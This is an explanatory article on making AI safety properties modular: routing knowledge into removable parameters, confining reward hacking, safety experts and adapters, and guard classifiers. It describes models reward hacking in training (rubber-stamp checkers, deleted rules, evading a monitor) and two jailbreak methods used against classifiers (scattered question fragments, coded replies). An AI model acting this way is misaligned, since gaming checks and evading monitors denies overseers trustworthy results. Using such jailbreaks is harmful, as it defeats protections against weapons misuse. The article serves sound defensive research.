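Ordinary training leaves refusal and character traits in variables that many parts of a network share. Developers could instead try to decide, before training starts, where a network will store something. Gradient routing does this by letting chosen data update only chosen parameters. Golechha and colleagues used a reward for separate clusters, which divides a network but doesn't determine what each part does.

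Researchers usually evaluate the method by deleting those parameters and checking that the target ability disappears while the others remain. This tests localization, specificity and one part of causal role, which is whether removing the parameters removes the ability. Some researchers also test the other part by putting the parameters back and checking that the ability returns.

### How gradient routing works

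A network learns from each example in two passes. In the forward pass, it makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the training software calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how much a small change in that parameter would affect the prediction error. The software then adjusts the parameter in the direction that reduces the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) leaves the forward pass as it is and multiplies some of the gradients by a mask that depends on the data. A mask of 1 lets a gradient through, and a mask of 0 blocks it.

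Their procedure for removing a capability from a language model has four steps.

1. Label the training data that involves the capability.
2. Add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
3. Train on all the data. On labelled data, use the mask to block or reduce changes to the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from it.
4. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other data to repair the damage.

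A toy calculation shows what the mask does. Suppose a network's prediction is the sum of two parameters, a + b, which both start at 0, and the correct answer is 1. The error is (1 − a − b)², so each parameter has a gradient of −2(1 − a − b), or −2 at the start. If each step subtracts a quarter of its gradient from each parameter, ordinary training takes both to 0.5 in one step. The prediction is then correct, but deleting b would remove only half of what the network learned. If a mask multiplies a's gradient by 0, only b changes. It goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over three steps, and deleting it returns the prediction to 0.

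Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws the pictures from those numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder given only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by default. When an ordinary network was trained on only one of the two sets of digits, its 32 numbers still held enough information to redraw the other set well.

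### Why unlabelled data may settle in the same place

Data filtering leaves text labelled as dangerous out of the training data. But labels are never complete, and the model still learns from whatever the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues think gradient routing can confine some of that learning to a chosen region of the network, through an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled data creates useful features in that region, and those features then help the model predict related text that nobody labelled. Because the prediction error on that text is already low, training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

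The toy network shows the effect too. Suppose b has reached 0.875 when training reaches an unlabelled example with the same correct answer. The error is small, so both gradients are −0.25 and both parameters move by 0.0625. Parameter a ends at 0.0625, whereas it would have reached 0.5 if the unlabelled example had come first.

Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one coordinate of the residual stream in a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas", "Florida" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

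They also trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, though it also made the model worse at other stories. A version of DEMIX, with one expert for woodland stories and one for everything else, removed nothing unless every woodland story had a label. This fits the explanation, because the woodland expert in DEMIX doesn't run on unlabelled stories, so it can't reduce the error on them and the other expert has to learn about forests.

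A larger test showed that specificity can be poor. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model had evidently been using them heavily for general text too. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text and retrained it on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would come back. The error remained 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. This showed that the deleted neurons had held something specific to biology, which had not been clear before the further training.

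### Less leakage

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes where the mask applies. The original method blocks the error signal as it passes back through the network, which also alters the gradients of parameters further back and lets labelled text update some weights outside the chosen region. The new version, selective gradient masking, calculates every gradient as usual and then discards those for parameters outside the region. It treats three kinds of data differently.

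| Data | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the material to remove | Whole network | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as material to keep | Reserved parameters set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The second row gives the model practice at working without the reserved parameters, so that deleting them later does less damage.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of this number to the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% here.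 For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though a 64-million-parameter model is still tiny.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how much training on each kind of text would change each part of the network. With the masks off, Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters. But Spanish and English text changed the other parameters by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage if only the size of the changes matters. The researchers suggest that their direction matters too.

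They next removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the model knew less biology than one trained without the biology articles, probably because the latter still learned some biology from articles on medicine and chemistry. However, the method required about 5% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Deleting the parameters also made the knowledge slow to recover. The model needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to reach the level of an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained with strict filtering. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted material, needed only 50 steps, which suggests that most of its knowledge was still there.

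### Removable modules for dual-use knowledge

To withhold dangerous knowledge from some users but not others, a developer who relied on filtering would need a separately trained model for each group. GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, trains one model with a large core and several small modules in each feed-forward layer. The output of such a layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. This resembles an MoE layer, but there is no router, because the labels on the training data determine which modules run.

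When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Updating the core more often improves the model's performance on virology but makes the separation worse. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

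Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training when its error on a subject matched the modified model's, and divide the computation used up to that point by the total for the ordinary model's training. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and matched the modified model's error on virology at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. A perfect method would give at least 1 for subjects the model should know and 0 for those it shouldn't.

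Expecting a score of zero on a removed subject is unrealistic, because subjects overlap. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines with the module for those stories turned off, and a model trained without those stories scored 0.65. Both had learned much of what they needed from other stories. On the topics that each version was meant to keep, GRAM averaged 0.95 and filtering averaged 0.96.

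The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM roughly matched filtering in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions tested, while GRAM needed one. Because developers can switch each of GRAM's four modules on or off independently, they can get 16 versions (2⁴) from that one run.

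A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the four subjects, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject, using a standard technique called LoRA. This matched GRAM when one add-on was active, but performance generally fell when several were active together. LoRA also did worse than GRAM when only half of the training data had labels. The compute ratio on removed subjects was then 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Absorption would explain this difference, but the researchers haven't tested that directly.

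The researchers tested whether the removed knowledge could be recovered by training each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from each removed subject. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. This training budget represents an attacker with limited resources, and the researchers expect a larger budget to restore some of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

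GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. One possible reason is that small models are mostly still learning the general structure of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones gain more from the details of each subject. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one of each size and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model scored unexpectedly high on virology.

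In a further test, they gradually raised the strength of a single module from zero to one. The corresponding ability returned to its normal level, and performance on general text didn't change. This is good evidence for both halves of causal role and for specificity. But it applies to models fresh from pretraining, and nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

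### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place when pretraining begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a trained MoE model, in which hazardous and harmless knowledge are already mixed. Its method, REX, moves the hazardous knowledge into new experts.

1. In each layer, find the eight experts whose use rises most when the model reads hazardous text instead of general text. Add a copy of each one and weaken the originals.
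2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones. Both update the router, with penalties that push it to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Clean up what remains by applying RMU lightly to the other experts.

During the second step, the original experts process general text without the new ones, and nothing refreshes their hazardous knowledge, so it should fade. The table shows how well this worked in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The biology test asks four-option questions about hazardous topics, so guessing would score 25%.

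| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Cleanup applied to the original model | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |

The full procedure cut the biology score by 50.8 points, but only 20.3 of those came from deleting the experts, and the other 30.5 came from the cleanup. So a large amount of hazardous knowledge had stayed in the original experts, or in parts that REX doesn't train during the move, such as the attention layers.

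The new experts also hold the knowledge. When Jin and colleagues put them back into the cleaned model, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. The experts therefore pass the activation half of the causal role test much more clearly than the removal half. This can happen when a network stores the same knowledge in two places. An auditor who saw only the effect of adding the experts would overestimate how well they confine the knowledge.

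The choice of experts matters. In a second model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. The loss is fairly but not entirely specific to biology. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of the general knowledge test but account for 57% to 75% of the decline in its score across the three models tested. REX also removes a good deal of harmless biology knowledge along with the hazardous kind.

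REX's advantage over ordinary unlearning appears when training continues. The researchers fine-tuned each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life-science material removed. RMU alone had the lowest initial biology score of the competing methods, but its score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while REX's rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. Another competing method finished slightly below RMU, at 76.0%, but it had removed little initially.

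The 42.8% depends on an extra precaution. Jin and colleagues reattached the hazardous experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so that those experts could absorb whatever hazardous knowledge came back. When they fine-tuned the reduced model directly, its score rose to 63.0%. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the deleted experts, so 63.0% is probably a better guide to what would happen after release. Even that figure may understate the recovery, because the fine-tuning data wasn't chosen to restore the knowledge. Results also vary between models, and Intern-S2's score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the precaution.

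### Experts that share a document

Labelling data by subject is expensive, and the categories may not suit the model. EMO, an MoE model by Wang and colleagues, uses only document boundaries instead of these labels. Most documents stay on one subject, so making all the tokens in a document share a limited set of experts should lead the experts to specialise by subject.

For each document, EMO averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. The router then selects each token's experts only from this pool. Suppose there are four experts with averages of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and d = 2, so the pool contains experts 1 and 2. A token with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 would normally go to expert 3, but now goes to expert 2. During training, d varies randomly between documents, which lets developers choose later how many experts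 to keep. Wang and colleagues also measure load balance across many documents at once, so that balancing doesn't conflict with the shared pools.

EMO, a model trained on a trillion tokens, has 128 experts per layer, of which each token uses eight. It was tested on questions about one subject at a time, such as physics or history, using only the experts most relevant to that subject. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered its score by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data. Keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3 points, compared with 15. A single worked example was enough to choose a good set of experts. With all its experts, EMO performed about as well as the standard model.

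The groups of experts also correspond to recognisable subjects. When the researchers clustered tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's clusters included health, US politics, and film and music reviews. The standard model's clusters included prepositions and definite articles, much like the word-level patterns in MoE models trained without such constraints.

These results show that a small set of experts is nearly sufficient for handling a subject. A developer who wanted to withhold that capability would need the model to lose its knowledge of the subject when the set is removed, which the results don't show. The attention layers and one expert in each layer process every document, and other experts may hold overlapping knowledge, as the original experts in REX did. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups of experts to control what a model can do, but leave this to future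 work.

### From knowledge to dispositions

These experiments show that developers can confine labelled knowledge, and whole subject areas, to chosen parameters to a useful degree. Values are harder to confine because nearly any text can involve them. Routing every text in which honesty matters to an "honesty" region would also teach that region maths, medicine and business. EMO's method would work against such a region, because experts specialise by being in some documents' pools and not others, and an honesty expert would have to be in every pool.

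Absorption might get around this. If developers labelled a few clear cases of a disposition, the features that formed in the chosen region might handle unlabelled cases too. This would work only if the disposition relied on the same features in every subject. If a model's values are many separate influences, as shard theory proposes, the labelled cases might capture only a few of them.

Cloud and colleagues tested a simple goal of this kind in a reinforcement-learning experiment. They wanted an agent on a 5 × 5 grid to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The agent had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. In some episodes, the training software had data on whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost, and it updated only the matching expert. In the rest it lacked this data, so it rewarded the agent for reaching either one and updated everything. The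 agent's input always showed whether a square was under observation.

When the researchers only penalised the agent for reaching ghosts they could see, it learned to avoid those and head for nearby ghosts they couldn't see. With gradient routing, they could rely on the diamond expert afterwards, and the agent headed for diamonds even when unobserved, so the expert carried a goal that didn't depend on supervision. With 5% observation, this method did about as well as the others did with 30%. But this was a simple setting, with two possible goals, each with an obvious label, and a network of only about 273,000 parameters.

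### Confining a tendency to cheat

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues ran a stronger test in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They tried to confine reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is closer to a disposition than knowledge of virology is, because a model can cheat at many tasks.

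The GRAFT method freezes a language model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, one for wanted behaviour and one for unwanted. A monitor flags some of the model's attempts as cheating. Flagged attempts update only the unwanted set, at double strength, and all other attempts update both. The monitor never changes the reward, so learning to fool it doesn't increase the model's reward. The model also trains on separate tasks with the unwanted set switched off. At the end, the developers delete the unwanted set.

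In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned both a solution and the program that checked it. It could cheat by writing a checker that accepts anything, deleting a rule from the checker, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the first. Penalising the model whenever the monitor caught it eliminated that form of cheating, but the model then deleted rules in about 26% of its attempts, and a developer relying on the monitor would have thought it was honest. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the chosen parameters were deleted and 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% before training. It also solved more puzzles honestly than before training.

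The model never took up undetected kinds of cheating, so this result doesn't show that deleting the unwanted neurons removes them. It was already cheating successfully in the detectable way, so training put little pressure on it to find others. Better evidence comes from six toy tasks with a much smaller model. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor didn't detect "indeed". In some of these tasks, the model kept using undetectable kinds of cheating throughout training, and deleting the unwanted neurons suppressed those too.

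Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing coding tasks. Half the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered records each cheated about 30% of the time. This is strong suppression, though developers don't always want a model to ignore an explicit instruction. Without the instruction, most methods produced so little cheating that the comparison was unclear. Each method also had only one training run.

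For values, it matters most whether the confined part carries a general tendency to cheat or only tricks for number puzzles. The researchers tested the puzzle-trained model on two sets of ordinary programming problems.

| Version of the model | Cheating, first set | Cheating, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| Trained, unwanted neurons present | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| Trained, unwanted neurons deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

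In the second set, the model mostly cheated by copying the expected answers into its program, a trick that the number puzzles hadn't allowed. So the unwanted neurons had learned something broader than the tricks they were trained on. But both sets of problems used nearly the same format as the puzzles. When Ward and colleagues changed the format more, in five further variants, the cheating carried over to only one. In the other four, the model cheated about as often as it had before training, and deleting the neurons made it 3 to 7 percentage points worse at the tasks. The tendency to cheat had therefore spread to similar tasks but not to all tasks, and the neurons had also learned some useful skills.

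The method can also fail during training if the model cheats in every attempt, because it then never produces honest solutions for the other neurons to learn from. And if the detected and undetected forms of cheating have too little in common, deleting the unwanted neurons won't remove the undetected forms. The evidence for absorption was also weak. In exploratory tests on the toy tasks, the changes to the two sets of neurons didn't separate as clearly as they had in the Spanish experiment.

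A related method, described in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), first trains an add-on to produce an unwanted trait. It then freezes the add-on, attaches it while the model learns a task, and removes it before release. The paper reports that this suppressed unwanted traits better on average than several alternatives in nine experiments, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. GRAFT did better than this method in the 32-billion-parameter test.

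### A part that has to stay

These methods all confine something that developers may want to remove, whereas a safety module would have to stay in the model and keep working. The closest attempt to confine a safeguard is *SafeEvo* (2026). It searches a model that has not yet had safety training for a small set of connected parts that can produce refusals, then applies the safety training to those parts alone. This limits which parameters the training changes, but the parts were already in the network and may also serve other functions. The experiment also covers only refusal, not wider values.

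Training a safeguard into its own parameters wouldn't make it encapsulated either. A gradient mask controls which parameters a training example updates, but it doesn't limit the information those parameters use when the model runs. GRAM's modules and the neurons that GRAFT adds take their input from the shared residual stream, so a safeguard built the same way would still depend on what the earlier layers write there.

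## What happens when safety is built as a separate part?

Developers have built safety as a separate part both inside and outside networks. Morrison and colleagues trained a safety expert with their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), and measured a model before and after adding it, which makes this example especially informative. Their results concern localization, specificity and the removal half of causal role. Encapsulation is the most useful test for guards that run beside or outside a model, because these guards differ greatly in how much they read.

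### A safety expert trained on its own

BAR turns an ordinary dense model into a mixture-of-experts model in four stages.

1. Start with a finished chat model, here one with 7 billion parameters. Freeze its feed-forward blocks and keep them as an "anchor" expert.
2. For each new domain, train a model with two experts, the anchor and a new one. The maths and code experts get mid-training (more next-token prediction, on text about the subject), then fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The tool-use and safety experts get only fine-tuning.
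3. Put all five experts into one model. The experts share the attention layers and some other parts, so wherever the separate runs changed those parts, average the different versions.
4. Freeze everything except the router, and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning data from all the domains.

The shared parts stay frozen during mid-training. Fine-tuning can also change the layers that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores, and reinforcement learning can change everything the experts share. Stricter freezing didn't work. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own subject with the token layers frozen, compared with 46.4 otherwise, and the maths expert made no progress in reinforcement learning with the shared layers frozen. Some of the new behaviour evidently needed changes outside the experts.

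In the main version of the merged model, all five experts process every token, and the router only sets how much weight each one gets. The table shows how the safety score changed as Morrison and colleagues added experts. The score averages five tests. One checks whether the model answers harmless requests, and the other four deal mainly with harmful ones.

| Model | Safety score | Harmless requests | Average of the other four tests |
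|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 51.3 | 100.0 | 39.1 |
| Maths expert added | 69.5 | 98.8 | 62.2 |
| Code expert added | 72.4 | 98.8 | 65.9 |
| Tool-use expert added | 74.9 | 98.8 | 68.9 |
| Safety expert added | 94.0 | 88.0 | 95.5 |

The score rose by 42.7 points. More than half of that gain, 23.6 points, came before the model had a safety expert, and the expert added the other 19.1.

Some of the experts' safety behaviour came from general chat and instruction data, which the researchers mixed into every expert's fine-tuning. The maths expert scored 43.2 on safety after fine-tuning on maths alone, below the initial model's 51.3, and 72.7 with general data mixed in. The general data can't be the whole explanation, because the initial model had already trained on it and still scored only 51.3. After that training, the initial model had gone through reinforcement learning for following precise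 instructions, which may have made it more willing to comply with harmful ones. The experiments don't separate these effects.

A model can also score well on safety because it is damaged. The tool-use expert scored 73.2 on safety when it was trained without general data, although nobody had taught it to refuse anything. But leaving out that data lowered its score on harmless requests from 99.2 to 62.8 and roughly halved its conversation score. Some of its apparent safety was probably a failure to give useful answers.

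The safety expert's effects were fairly specific to safety. Adding it changed the scores for maths, code and tool use by less than two points each, though the score for following precise instructions fell from 70.8 to 66.0. Over-refusal was a bigger problem, with the score on harmless requests falling from 98.8 to 88.0. A dense model retrained on all the fine-tuning data together scored slightly lower than BAR on safety overall, at 92.8, but scored 98.8 on harmless requests. BAR refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, so its higher safety average doesn't clearly show that modular training is better.

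Morrison and colleagues also limited how many experts could process each token, and trained a new router for each limit. With only one expert active, the model still scored 86.5 on safety, while its maths score fell from 56.2 to 12.2 and its code score from 49.9 to 10.3. This doesn't show that safety sits in a single expert, because the router can pick a different expert for every token in every layer, and the paper doesn't report which ones it picked. Refusing may also be less affected by the limit than maths is, because a refusal is short and follows a standard pattern, while one bad step ruins a proof. The safety score may also have stayed high because a weakened model is less able to give a harmful answer that counts as a successful attack.

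BAR shows that developers can train safety separately and keep nearly all of it after merging. The safety expert scored 94.6 in its own two-expert model and 94.0 in the merged one, even though it trained with the original attention layers and then ran with averaged ones, which the maths and code runs had changed. Replacing the maths or code expert with a better version moved the safety score by about one point at most. The researchers did not try replacing the safety expert itself.

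It is still unclear what makes the merged model safe. Its safe behaviour may come mostly from the safety expert, or partly from the general data that every expert was trained on, and the mechanism that recognises harmful requests may be in the shared layers. Comparing the last two rows of the table doesn't isolate the effect of removing the safety expert, because the models also differ in their routers and averaged layers. A cleaner test would delete the safety expert from the finished model and change nothing else.

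### Adapters that read a frozen model

An expert in a BAR model writes to the residual stream, so it affects everything that later layers do. A more separate design would read the model's internal states without changing them. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) freeze a language model and run a small add-on, called an adapter, beside it. The adapter reads the model's internal states at every layer and classifies each request or reply as safe or unsafe. The model works exactly as it did before and does not depend on the adapter.

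The Apple researchers compared their adapters with two stand-alone guard models, which have to read the text from scratch. One was about as small as the adapter. The other was a fine-tuned copy of the full model, which doubles the computation, whereas an adapter adds less than 1%. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B as AUC, the chance that a guard rates a random unsafe example as riskier than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

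| Guard | Hate speech | Unsafe requests | Unsafe replies | Made-up content in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, 25 million parameters | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Simple linear classifier on internal states | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Best adapter | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Stand-alone, 7 billion parameters | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The best adapter matched or beat the full-size guard here. With Mistral and Gemma models, the full-size guard was slightly better on every test.

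The last column is the most relevant to modularity. A small stand-alone guard detects unsafe requests nearly as well as the adapter, perhaps because such requests often contain telling words. But it performs close to chance when it has to detect that a summary contains something the original text did not, which takes comprehension. The adapter gets that comprehension from the large model's internal states. So although the adapter's parameters are separate, the large model does much of the processing behind its verdicts, and the adapter is not encapsulated in Fodor's sense. A developer can retrain the adapter freely, but retraining the large model could change the states that the adapter learned to read.

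Krishna and colleagues also built adapters that change what the model writes. Such an adapter gives its own score to each possible next token, and the system blends it with the model's score:

final score = λ × model's score + (1 − λ) × adapter's score

Suppose the model gives "Sure" a score of 4 and "Sorry" a score of 1, and the adapter gives them 0 and 5. With λ = 1, the adapter has no effect and "Sure" scores higher. With λ = 0.5, the blended scores are 2 and 3, so "Sorry" scores higher. Developers can therefore adjust how cautious the system is by changing λ, without retraining anything.

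The best results came from using two adapters together, one of which detected unsafe requests and switched on the other only for those requests. The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with no explicit safety training.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Conversation (higher is better) | General knowledge | Harmfulness of answers (lower is safer) | Jailbreak test (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
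| Unmodified | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Small adapter, switched on when needed | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Copy of the last two layers, switched on when needed | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |

The small adapter matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on safety and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Much of this was due to the switch. When the same adapter ran all the time, its best setting reduced harmfulness by only 45% and still lowered the conversation score by 9%. The comparison is also a little unfair to fine-tuning, which had no switch. A developer could run the fine-tuned and original models side by side and choose between them, but this would take twice the computing resources.

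The second adapter learned from people's preferences between pairs of replies, so it holds something closer to values than a list of banned topics. But it acts only when the first adapter flags a request. The first adapter would not flag a request to summarise a company's results for investors, so whether the summary mentioned a bad quarter would still depend on the unmodified model.

### Guard classifiers

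Guard classifiers are separate models that check a language model's inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a pair of them for Anthropic. The researchers started with a "constitution" that describes permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate many examples of both, and trained the classifiers on those examples. One classifier read the user's request and the other read the reply as the model wrote it. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

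Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, and attackers exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking software and asks the model to reassemble them, so the request looks innocent. In the other, the model replies in an agreed code, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looks innocent when read without the request.

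The first improvement let one classifier read the reply together with the request. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five. The rate of such attacks roughly halved, but the guard cost 50% more to run. The more encapsulated guard was therefore weaker, because whether a reply is dangerous can depend on anything earlier in the conversation. Fodor's argument about belief predicts this kind of trouble for any part that has to judge meaning from limited information.

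In the final version, a linear probe checks every conversation while the protected model writes. The probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. It averages its score over recent tokens so that one odd token doesn't block a reply. If the score is high, a separate classifier also reads the conversation, and the system combines their scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe. A probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small stand-alone language model. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation required.

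The probe worked best when it read all the layers, so the information about harm is apparently spread through the network. It also made different mistakes from the external classifier, which is why combining them helped. On its own, the probe wrongly flagged legitimate scientific questions more often.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
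| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last system the most robust of the four, but the evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks because the counts are so small. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the first, testers would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Better evidence is that nobody found an attack on the last system that worked on all eight questions, while testers found four against the first. Nobody in the main testing programme found one against the third system either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

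Anthropic released one underlying model under two names with different safeguards, which shows how separate such guards can be from the model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has the full set, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has some of them lifted. When a safeguard triggered in Fable 5, an older model answered instead, which at launch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after one jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

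Developers can also loosen a guard without retraining the model behind it. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked nearly all questions about biology, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution over several weeks and cut the number of blocked questions by about 85%. Such a targeted change would be hard to make if the safety behaviour were spread through the model's weights.

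Guard classifiers enforce content rules. They can block a reply in a forbidden category, but they don't choose between permitted replies, so they don't hold values in the sense used here. They also don't remove the need for caution about the model itself. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

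Anthropic also has Claude check conversations itself, without a separate classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after it replies, stating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should look at it. With Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures don't account for harmful conversations that both methods missed. The assessment comes too late to block the reply, but it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

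Self-assessment is appealing because it should improve as the model does. Krishna and colleagues tried a similar approach with much weaker models, asking each to judge its own replies. The AUC for unsafe replies rose from 0.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.73 for one with 14 billion. But an attack that misleads the model about a request may also distort its assessment.

### A governor for weapons and a module for costs

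Two designs from robotics and AI theory give safety a more prominent place than a text filter does. In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots and named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine. The rest of the robot selects an action, and the governor checks it before any weapon fires.

The governor uses two kinds of written constraint. Prohibitions come from the laws of war, and obligations come from the orders for the mission. The robot may use force only if

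no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation requires it.

If an attack passes, a further step searches for the weapon and aiming point that would harm civilians least, and the robot holds its fire if no option is acceptable. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The mission called for an attack, but the governor blocked it because attacks on cemeteries were prohibited.

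Arkin's governor reads a symbolic description of the situation, such as "enemy fighters, in a cemetery". It can stop a weapon from firing but doesn't control anything else the robot does. It enforces rules and uses a fixed calculation to limit civilian harm, so it is much more encapsulated than a guard that has to interpret a conversation. The hard part is left to the system that produces the description, which has to work out that the people are fighters and not mourners. Fodor raised this input problem against a cheat-detecting module.

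Yann LeCun's cost module comes closer to holding values, because it ranks everything the system might do. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he divided an agent into several modules, including a world model that predicts what will happen and a cost module that scores the predictions. The agent imagines different sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The cost of a state s has two parts:

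C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

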